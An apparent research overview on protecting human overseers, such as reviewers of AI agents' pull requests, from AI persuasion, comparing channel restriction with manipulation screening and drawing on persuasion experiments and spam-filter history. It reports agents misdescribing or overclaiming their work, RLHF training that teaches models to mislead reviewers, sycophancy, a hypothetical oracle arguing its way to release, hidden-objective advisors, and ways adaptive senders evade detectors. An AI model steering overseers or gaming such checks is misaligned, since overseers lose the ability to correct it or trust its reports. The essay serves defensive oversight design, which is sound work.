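# Protecting human overseers from AI persuasion: restricting channels or judging content

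## Two ways to shield an overseer from a persuasive model

In human oversight of AI, a person, the overseer, reviews what an AI model does and can approve or stop it. Much of what the overseer knows about the model's work comes from the model's own summaries, explanations and answers to questions. This is a weakness because text that informs people can also persuade them. In experiments, AI-written content can influence people as effectively as human-written content, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Designers of oversight schemes can respond in two broad ways. They can restrict the channels and formats a model uses to communicate with the overseer, regardless of content, or they can allow its messages but screen them for manipulation.

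In software development, for example, an AI coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) changes some code to complete a task. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into a project's shared code, and writes a description of the change. An engineer reads the code and the description, then approves or rejects the change.

These descriptions are the main channel between agents and reviewers, and they are mostly accurate. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 agent-written pull requests for how well the description matched the code and found a bad mismatch in 406 (1.7%). They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched cases by hand. In 45.4% of those, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, and in another 22.0% it left out significant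 changes.

### What the engineer decides

Engineers decide whether the evidence for a change is good enough to merge it, rarely establishing that the change is correct, and they report requiring stronger evidence when AI wrote it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes. For AI-written changes, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones, and they relied less on test coverage. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

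It is less clear whether engineers can do this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents generate. Agents also ask permission for actions, such as running a command or reading a file that holds passwords. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

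Reviewers also seem to become less attentive with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The agents may have improved over the seven months studied, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. But a reviewer who inspects less of the code probably relies more on the description.

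### Why a model might push for approval

The most ordinary reason is a mistaken goal. The developers want correct code, while the agent in effect pursues a closed ticket or a merged pull request. Any description that gets the change merged serves that goal, even an inaccurate one. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. This is consistent with a mistaken goal, but also with incompetence.

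Training can also reward approval directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with a high predicted rating, called the reward. If the raters like being agreed with, responses that agree with them will get higher rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training magnifies this preference. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the training pressure, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

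Suppose an engineer has misdiagnosed a bug, the untrained model is equally likely to endorse or correct the diagnosis, and endorsing it earns one more point of reward. Training then raises the share of endorsements from 50% to 73% at β = 1 and to 88% at β = 2, even if nobody intends this. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered.

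Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the consequences on real reviewers. They rewarded a small coding model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, to imitate the way people check programs, and did not instruct it to mislead anyone. Computer science and engineering students then had ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. After training, the students approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although correctness barely improved. They accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The wrong programs had become harder to read and more likely to pass the sort of test a reviewer writes.

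Finally, a model could push for approval deliberately, because approval serves some aim of its own. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, analysed an "Oracle", an AI system that can act only by answering questions. They assumed that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, that it earns its highest reward by escaping, and that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it. Under these assumptions, the system gives that answer. They chose pessimistic assumptions on the reasoning that a design that is safe under them is also safe in easier conditions. The assumptions are not findings about any existing agent. An engineer usually can't tell a deliberate aim from a side effect of training, so a shield that depends on telling them apart would not be much use.

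### Persuasion, manipulation and honest mistakes

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful definitions. It defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is a form of manipulation that instils false beliefs.

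An agent uses rational persuasion when it points to a failing test and shows how its change makes the test pass. It uses manipulation if it also falsely claims that two senior engineers have already signed off. Real messages often mix the two, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client in the same conversation.

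*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats two kinds of harm from manipulation as separate things to measure. Process harm lies in the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, whether or not it works. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. Someone who runs an oversight scheme cares mostly about outcome harm, which rational persuasion can also cause. For example, El-Sayed and colleagues describe a person who follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

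The same thing can happen to the engineer. The agent might propose deleting an old function and report that nothing in the project calls it, that all tests pass, and that the deletion removes 400 lines of dead code. Every statement is true and the argument is good, so the engineer approves. But a billing script in a different project, which neither of them can see, calls the function once a month, and the next round of invoices fails. A perfect detector of manipulation would have correctly let the agent's message through.

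Incomplete explanations measurably affect how people judge even small pieces of code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge AI-generated assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both. Some assertions came with a comment that was true but left out one of the conditions. Programmers who saw such a comment were less accurate than those who saw an exact one (their odds of a right answer were 0.58 times as high) and more confident than those who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

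### The case for restricting channels

A channel is any path by which something a model produces reaches an overseer, intended or not. For a coding model, channels include the pull request description, code comments, names of variables and tests, log messages and replies to the engineer's questions. A message type is a permitted form of message, such as a yes-or-no answer, a fixed form or free text. Channel restriction means limiting which channels and message types a model may use, and the length and frequency of its messages, regardless of their content.

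In Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth Oracle", an early version of the idea, the system may only choose from a list of answers that its designers have written in advance and believe to be safe. At the extreme, the only answers are yes and no. For the coding agent, a milder version might remove the free-text description and the code comments. The engineer would see the code, test results from a separate system, and a short form on which the agent states whether the change affects stored data and whether it can be undone.

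Restricting the channel means nobody has to decide what a message means. A very simple program can check that a field contains "yes" or "no", and the check will work equally well if models become much more persuasive. Restriction also doesn't require anyone to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, since it blocks both the well-meant argument for deleting the function and the invented sign-offs. The agent can still give a false answer, but it can't add an argument to support it.

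### The case for judging content

Content judgment means having a person or a program decide whether each message is manipulative. The program is usually a classifier, which sorts items into categories. It typically gives each message a score, and its operator chooses how high a score must be to count as a warning. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a system that monitors a chat with a classifier and prompts the user to reconsider the exchange when it detects a manipulative pattern. *LLM Wardens* (2026) uses a warden, a second AI model that follows the conversation and privately sends notes to the person being persuaded.

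This approach preserves the explanation. Code shows what a program does, but often not why someone changed it or which alternatives they rejected, and an engineer who has to reconstruct those reasons will review fewer changes or review them worse. One developer in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted agents to explain clearly what they had changed before asking for approval. Good descriptions may also save time. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports that reviewers responded faster when descriptions were better structured, though simpler changes or better code could explain that.

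It is harder to show that explanations lead to better decisions. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports an experiment with 34 participants in which fuller explanations raised engineers' trust in AI review tools, but the design could not show whether they helped anyone catch a wrong recommendation. Kaufman and Murali found that even exact comments did not make programmers significantly more accurate than no comment. Their functions were short enough to read in a minute or two, and explanations may well matter more for a change that spans thirty unfamiliar files. Still, the best argument for judging content depends on explanations improving decisions, which researchers have so far mostly assumed rather than measured.

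A classifier can flag a harmless message as harmful (a false positive) or let a harmful one pass (a miss). Gong and colleagues' mismatch detector made both kinds of error, although it looks for inaccurate descriptions rather than manipulation as such. On 600 hand-labelled pull requests, it caught 55 of every 100 badly mismatched descriptions, and for every 55 it caught, it wrongly flagged about 19 others. An alternative detector caught 79 of every 100, but for every 79 it caught, it wrongly flagged roughly 870 others. Moving a classifier's threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. These ratios also depend on the mix of messages, and the sample was not drawn at random from everyday traffic.

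Manipulation is harder to screen for than inaccuracy, and catching its visible signs may not be enough. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A classifier that counts such cues could therefore miss effective messages even if it blocks crude ones.

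### Senders that adapt

Error rates like these describe a sender that ignores the detector, not an adaptive one that changes its messages in response. Gong and colleagues' score gives 40% of the weight to whether the file types a description mentions are among those the agent changed, 30% to whether its length suits the size of the change, and 30% to whether its wording suits the type of task. An agent that had learned this pattern could mention the right file types, write the right amount, and use the usual vocabulary of a bug fix, yet still misdescribe what the code does. Nothing suggests that the agents in the study did this, and they had no reason to, since the score did not affect whether their changes got merged.

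An AI system can adapt within a single conversation by adjusting its tactics to the user's replies, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out. It can also adapt over many attempts, by revising each rejected change and trying again, or over a whole course of training, as Wen and colleagues' coding model did. That model never saw the tests that the students wrote, yet its wrong programs often passed them. So a sender can adapt without any plan to defeat the defence if only messages that get through are rewarded.

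Email is the natural comparison because it also places a filter between a sender and a reader who has no time to study every message. The sender also learns from what gets through, since a spammer can try a thousand wordings, see which ones bring replies, and write more like those. Email providers have tried versions of both approaches, by judging what messages say and by checking or blocking where they come from. The comparison is imperfect, most obviously because the engineer wants the agent's code, while an email reader loses nothing if a spammer disappears.

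## Measuring how far a model's messages move a reader

How much protection is justified depends on how far a model's messages can shift an overseer's judgment. The two most informative studies are both from 2026, and neither exactly matches an overseer's situation. In one, AI models argued about public policy with members of the public. In the other, an AI agent took sides on choices that professional analysts had to make in their own work.

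### Models against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments, filing their plans before collecting data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the stance again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and nobody told the participant which. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the gap, in percentage points, between its participants' final ratings and the control group's, adjusted for each person's first rating.

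The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to people who argue for a living:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
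| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human side had advantages. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for another eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of 1.0 point could have been due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

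Averages on a 100-point scale can hide how many people change sides. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

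The fourth experiment measured donations instead of ratings. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity for seven years raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The sums were small, but the result shows that the models can change what people do as well as what they tell a researcher.

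### What shorter and slower replies changed

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the condition that matters most for an oversight scheme: they made the AI write about as briefly and as slowly as the debaters had. Its replies averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds, whereas the unrestricted AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. The restriction cut the AI's effect by 4.2 points, making it equal to that of the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

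Limiting throughput, the amount of text a sender delivers per unit of time, reduces AI persuasion but does not neutralise it. With each reply cut by four-fifths and a long wait added, the AI still moved attitudes by 9.7 points, as much as the coached debaters did. Without the restriction its effect was about 14 points, so the restriction removed about 30% of the effect. That 30% was the AI's advantage over very good human persuaders, which someone worried about political campaigns might reasonably care about. For an overseer, the relevant comparison is with having no persuader at all, and about 70% of the effect remains.

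The result is also less precise than it looks as a guide to setting limits. The slowed AI was both briefer and slower, so there is no telling which change did the work. And 55 words was an average, not a ceiling, because the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

E is the intended average length, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, M is the model's average length so far, and ℓ is the next day's target. If E were 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. This brings the average close to E but still lets individual replies run long. A designer would more likely choose a hard cap enforced by software, which could have a different effect.

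### Why more text persuades, and whether readers notice errors

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by delivering more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across the 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. When the AI was slowed, their scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points each, roughly twice as much as their scores for enjoyment or for feeling understood.

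This is decent evidence, but probably not enough to predict what a tighter limit would do. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. So the number of claims can't fully explain persuasion, and a designer should not assume that cutting claims from 12 to five would bring another large reduction in it.

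The reason extra claims work also matters, but the data can't settle it. Each claim might add a little to the case. Or readers might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and an overseer could perhaps learn to discount long messages. A longer list might instead be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader finds convincing. If so, a model that already knew which argument would work on its overseer could persuade them with one sentence.

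Accuracy seemed to make little difference. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). False claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones did, and they also correlated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The models moved average belief substantially in both directions. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and afterwards trusted AI more. However, instructing the model to provide only accurate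 information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracies, and a later correction reversed the effect. Truthfulness is therefore worth enforcing, but the enforcement can't depend on readers sensing that they are being misled. It has to come from the model's training, an independent test, or a second model acting as warden.

Enforcing truthfulness would not be enough for an overseer, though. An agent can steer someone a long way without saying anything false.

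### Experts and an agent that takes sides

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), put participants in a position closer to an overseer's. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, and had them analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The participants had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending it.

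*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices the experts faced, none of which had a single right answer. They had to decide whether to measure success as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to compare farms by adjusting for differences in level or by comparing changes over time. They also had to decide whether to assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms, and whether to weight farms equally or by how much they produced. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, adds that the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

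On the four analytical choices, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. The agent produced this effect without needing to lie, by arguing for one option and, as KIberblick notes, rarely explaining why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

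The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But an agent that influences the method may not need to argue for the conclusion. The coin flips for the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from an exploratory analysis of 50 people. If participants followed the agent independently on each choice, they would choose its preferred combination of all four about 55% of the time (0.86^4), compared with 6% by chance.

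When participants justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick, no one suspected that the agent's positions were preset, and participants who had followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else. Asking overseers whether a model influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out.

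#### Persuaded, or just going along?

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded participants or they merely went along with it, a crucial difference for a designer. There is evidence for both. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. That looks like persuasion, or at least yielding. But in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so many participants probably had no view to change.

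If the agent's arguments persuaded people, taking away its free text should help. If people were adopting whatever the agent proposed first, a form with a single tick-box marked "recommended" might steer them nearly as well. The coin flips varied which side the agent took, not whether it argued, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. Having overseers write down their own leaning before they see the model's is a simple precaution that helps in either case, and KIberblick also suggests it.

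The study has other limits. The agent was instructed to take sides, there was only one task, the data were synthetic, and the participants knew statistics but not farming. Nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. But agents without such instructions also have leanings. In a check with no preset side, the agent settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. If many overseers use the same model, it could push all of them the same way, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they were right.

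Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the agent clearly helped. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. It also reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, though a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference.

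Expertise seems to help more when there is an error to find. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often slowed down, broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output. These habits would catch a wrong calculation but might not catch a one-sided choice between two reasonable methods.

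#### When the advisor wants the worse option

The agent in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study had nothing to gain from either side. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment, published in September 2026, in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some of the AI advisors a harmful aim. The 233 participants faced ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. Some participants consulted a neutral advisor, and others consulted one with a hidden objective to promote an inferior option.

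The hidden objective multiplied the odds that people preferred the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of people called the neutral advisor helpful, compared with 86.8% for the advisor with the hidden objective and 78.9% for a version that could also draw on a set of established influence tactics. People may have sensed that something was slightly off, but not enough to protect themselves. Because these choices had a better answer, this experiment shows people ending up worse off, which the one with the analysts does not.

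### Single messages, personal details and voice

Many overseers decide after reading one description, without ever having a conversation with the model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a December 2025 study in *Science*, again with Kobi Hackenburg as lead author, compared conversations with single messages. It had nearly 77,000 UK participants, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, says it covered 19 models and more than 700 political issues. Two of the models moved attitudes 41% and 52% further in conversation than with a single message of about 200 words, so the single message had around two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

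This is close to the share of its effect that the slowed AI kept. It would be a guess to multiply the two shares and predict that a short, one-off message would have about half the effect of an unrestricted conversation. Both limits may work mainly by reducing how much information gets through, in which case multiplying them would count part of the same reduction twice. Older evidence also suggests that format matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI was about as persuasive as people on average, with results that varied widely depending on the model, the topic, and whether the AI was conversing or writing a one-off message.

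Personalisation has turned out to matter less than many people expected. Most of the worry about it came from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), in which 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater, which is like going from an even chance to about 64%. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a person.

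In the much larger *Science* study, personalisation added less than one percentage point on average, and the way developers trained and instructed a model mattered far more. The 2026 experiments also suggest that personalisation adds little. Most of the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts, and they did no better than those who relied on facts. Hiding the overseer's name and background from a model probably has few drawbacks, but on this evidence it should not be a main defence. However, these studies gave models only a few demographic facts or survey answers. An agent that has seen which arguments got its last 300 changes past a particular engineer has much more relevant information, and none of these experiments tested anything like that.

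There is little evidence on whether a model persuades better by voice than by text. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only typed conversations, but they cite recent studies in which political videos persuaded only slightly better than text, and in which attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive. This suggests that a speaking model would not be much more persuasive, but neither finding comes from a model talking to someone who has to approve its work. Speech is also slower than reading, so a voice channel might reduce how many claims reach the overseer, though this is speculation for now.

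### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policy stances. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on a second gift about four and a half months later.

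This decay matters a lot for elections, since a voter may not vote until months after the conversation. It is much less reassuring for oversight, because the engineer approves the change within minutes of reading the description, when the effect is near its peak, and the approved code stays in place after the effect has worn off. The decay is some reason to review important approvals again later, ideally without the original description. But the follow-up has no data on the first day or week, so designers can't use it to decide how long to wait.

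Overseers may also work with the same model for years, and a single conversation is a poor guide to its influence over that time. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports long-term studies of AI that seeks a relationship with its users. Over time, people wanted to interact with the AI more but enjoyed it less, and a moderate degree of relationship-seeking produced the strongest attachment. The studies did not test whether such attachment makes people approve more of a model's work, and engineers who use a coding agent all day may not become attached to it at all.

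### The gap between the laboratory and the world

The main objection to treating these effects as a serious threat is that they have not shown up outside experiments. Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had access to superhuman persuasion, its results should be visible by now, and that they aren't. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but stresses that this is hard to know. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that the models can persuade but expects it to be harder to turn this into real influence.

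*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that is the best evidence for the objection. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot built to argue quietly against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

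Most people also won't volunteer for a political conversation with an AI. According to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, only 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to have one. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get 14 minutes of sustained attention from people whom researchers aren't paying.

This argument seems largely right about elections to date, but it transfers badly to oversight. Tadepalli writes in the subtitle that AIs "can't make you listen", but an overseer's job is to listen. Everyone who reviews an agent's change has a reason to read its description, which concerns the decision they are about to make. A chatbot that has to wait for economic policy to come up may get few chances to persuade in eight weeks, whereas a coding agent gets one with every pull request.

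The analysts didn't know that their agent had a preset side, and the people choosing fitness trackers didn't know about their advisor's hidden objective, yet both groups moved a long way. So the quiet condition isn't necessarily the better analogy just because the engineer doesn't expect the agent to be campaigning for anything. It seems more likely that the quiet chatbot had little effect because it rarely got to argue about something its user was deciding at that moment, although differences between the tasks could also explain part of this.

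There are better reasons to think that overseers would be harder to move than survey participants. A participant who changes their opinion on a UK policy faces no consequences, while an engineer who merges broken code may have to fix it at night. Engineers also tend to skim, and they can't take in 37 claims from a description they don't read closely. Most importantly, an engineer can check claims about a program by running it, and survey participants have no equivalent way to check an argument about policy.

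How much checking helps depends on whether overseers do it and whether their checks can reveal the problem. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run their own tests but still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. Overseers may have no test to run when the choice is between two defensible methods, like those the analysts faced.

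## What spam filters achieved by judging content

Overseers often fail to notice that a message is misleading, so a designer might want software to check messages first. Spam filters have done this for email since the 1990s, against senders who profit whenever a message gets through. No other form of content judgment has faced senders who adapt to it for so long or on such a scale.

### Keyword rules and word statistics

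Early filters looked for words associated with spam, such as "Viagra", "FREE Offer" and "unsubscribe". As MCP Magazine's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) explains, these words also turn up in legitimate mail, and spammers soon switched to spellings like "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe". Even so, *A Plan for Spam* (2002), by the programmer Paul Graham, reports that looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives. Graham spent about six months writing more rules to catch the rest, and found that the stricter they got, the more legitimate mail they flagged.

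A rule of this kind also gives a bare yes or no. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, argued that a filter should produce a probability instead, because losing a real message usually costs the user much more than seeing a piece of junk. They used a naive Bayes classifier, which learns from messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. For each word it estimates a likelihood ratio: the share of spam that contains the word, divided by the share of legitimate mail that contains it. To judge a new message, it multiplies the ratios of the words it finds:

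odds of spam = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

The prior odds are the odds of spam before looking at the message, and each r is the ratio for one word. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent evidence, even though words like "mortgage" and "refinance" tend to appear together. It often works well anyway.

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A message contains "mortgage" (ratio 20), "guaranteed" (ratio 5) and "seminar" (ratio 0.1, because it is ten times as common in legitimate mail). The odds of spam are then 20 × 5 × 0.1 = 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. "Seminar" counts as evidence that the message is legitimate, and without it the odds would have been 100 to 1.

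Sahami and colleagues trained their filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones, flagging a message only if its probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk but also flagged 6.6% of the legitimate mail. They then tested a version that also used other features on all the mail one user received in a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and flagged 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of those three was spam that somebody had forwarded, and the other two were news stories the user didn't much care about.

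Graham's filter did far better, missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 with no false positives. It learned from about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate emails, and judged each new email by the fifteen words that most strongly indicated whether it was spam. To make false positives rarer, it counted every appearance of a word in legitimate mail twice. It sent an email to the spam folder if it calculated a spam probability above 90%. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) reports that an improved version let through 4 of about 1,750 spams in a month. He also reports 5 false positives in about 7,740 legitimate emails.

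These numbers come from a filter trained and tested on one person's mail. Graham received many emails about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word "Lisp" worked almost like a password. A filter that serves a whole company has fewer such words to rely on.

### Padding with innocent words

A spammer can use the same arithmetic to beat the filter. If the spammer keeps the sales pitch and adds three innocent words with a ratio of 0.2 each, the odds fall from 10 to 1 to 10 × 0.2³ = 0.08 to 1, and the probability of spam drops from 91% to about 7%. One added word would be enough to get below Graham's 90% threshold, since it lowers the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%.

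To get spam through by adding innocent words, a spammer has to know which words the filter counts as innocent. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) reports that when John Graham-Cumming added random words to a small spam, only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. By then so much spam contained random words that an unusual word was, if anything, a sign of spam.

Common words worked better, at least against one filter. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, made 1,000 versions of a one-sentence advertisement for a spyware remover, each with 100 common English words added. SpamBayes, an open-source statistical filter, had classed the original as certain spam. It classed 943 of the padded versions as legitimate and the other 57 as unsure. Training it on the original advertisement only reduced the 943 to 735. When Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu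 article on statistical attacks*, repeated the test on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, 781 of 1,000 versions passed. But none of Wittel and Wu's versions got past CRM114, a filter that also analyzes sequences of words. All these results come from one very short advertisement, so they show that padding can work but not how often it would.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, ran a much larger test. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, a method that sets the weights of all the words jointly so as to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. With both filters set to flag 10% of legitimate mail, Lowd and Meek worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through:

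| What the spammer does | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public collections of text | 112 words | 149 words |
| Sends test messages and keeps the first good words found | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Sends test messages and searches for the best words | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

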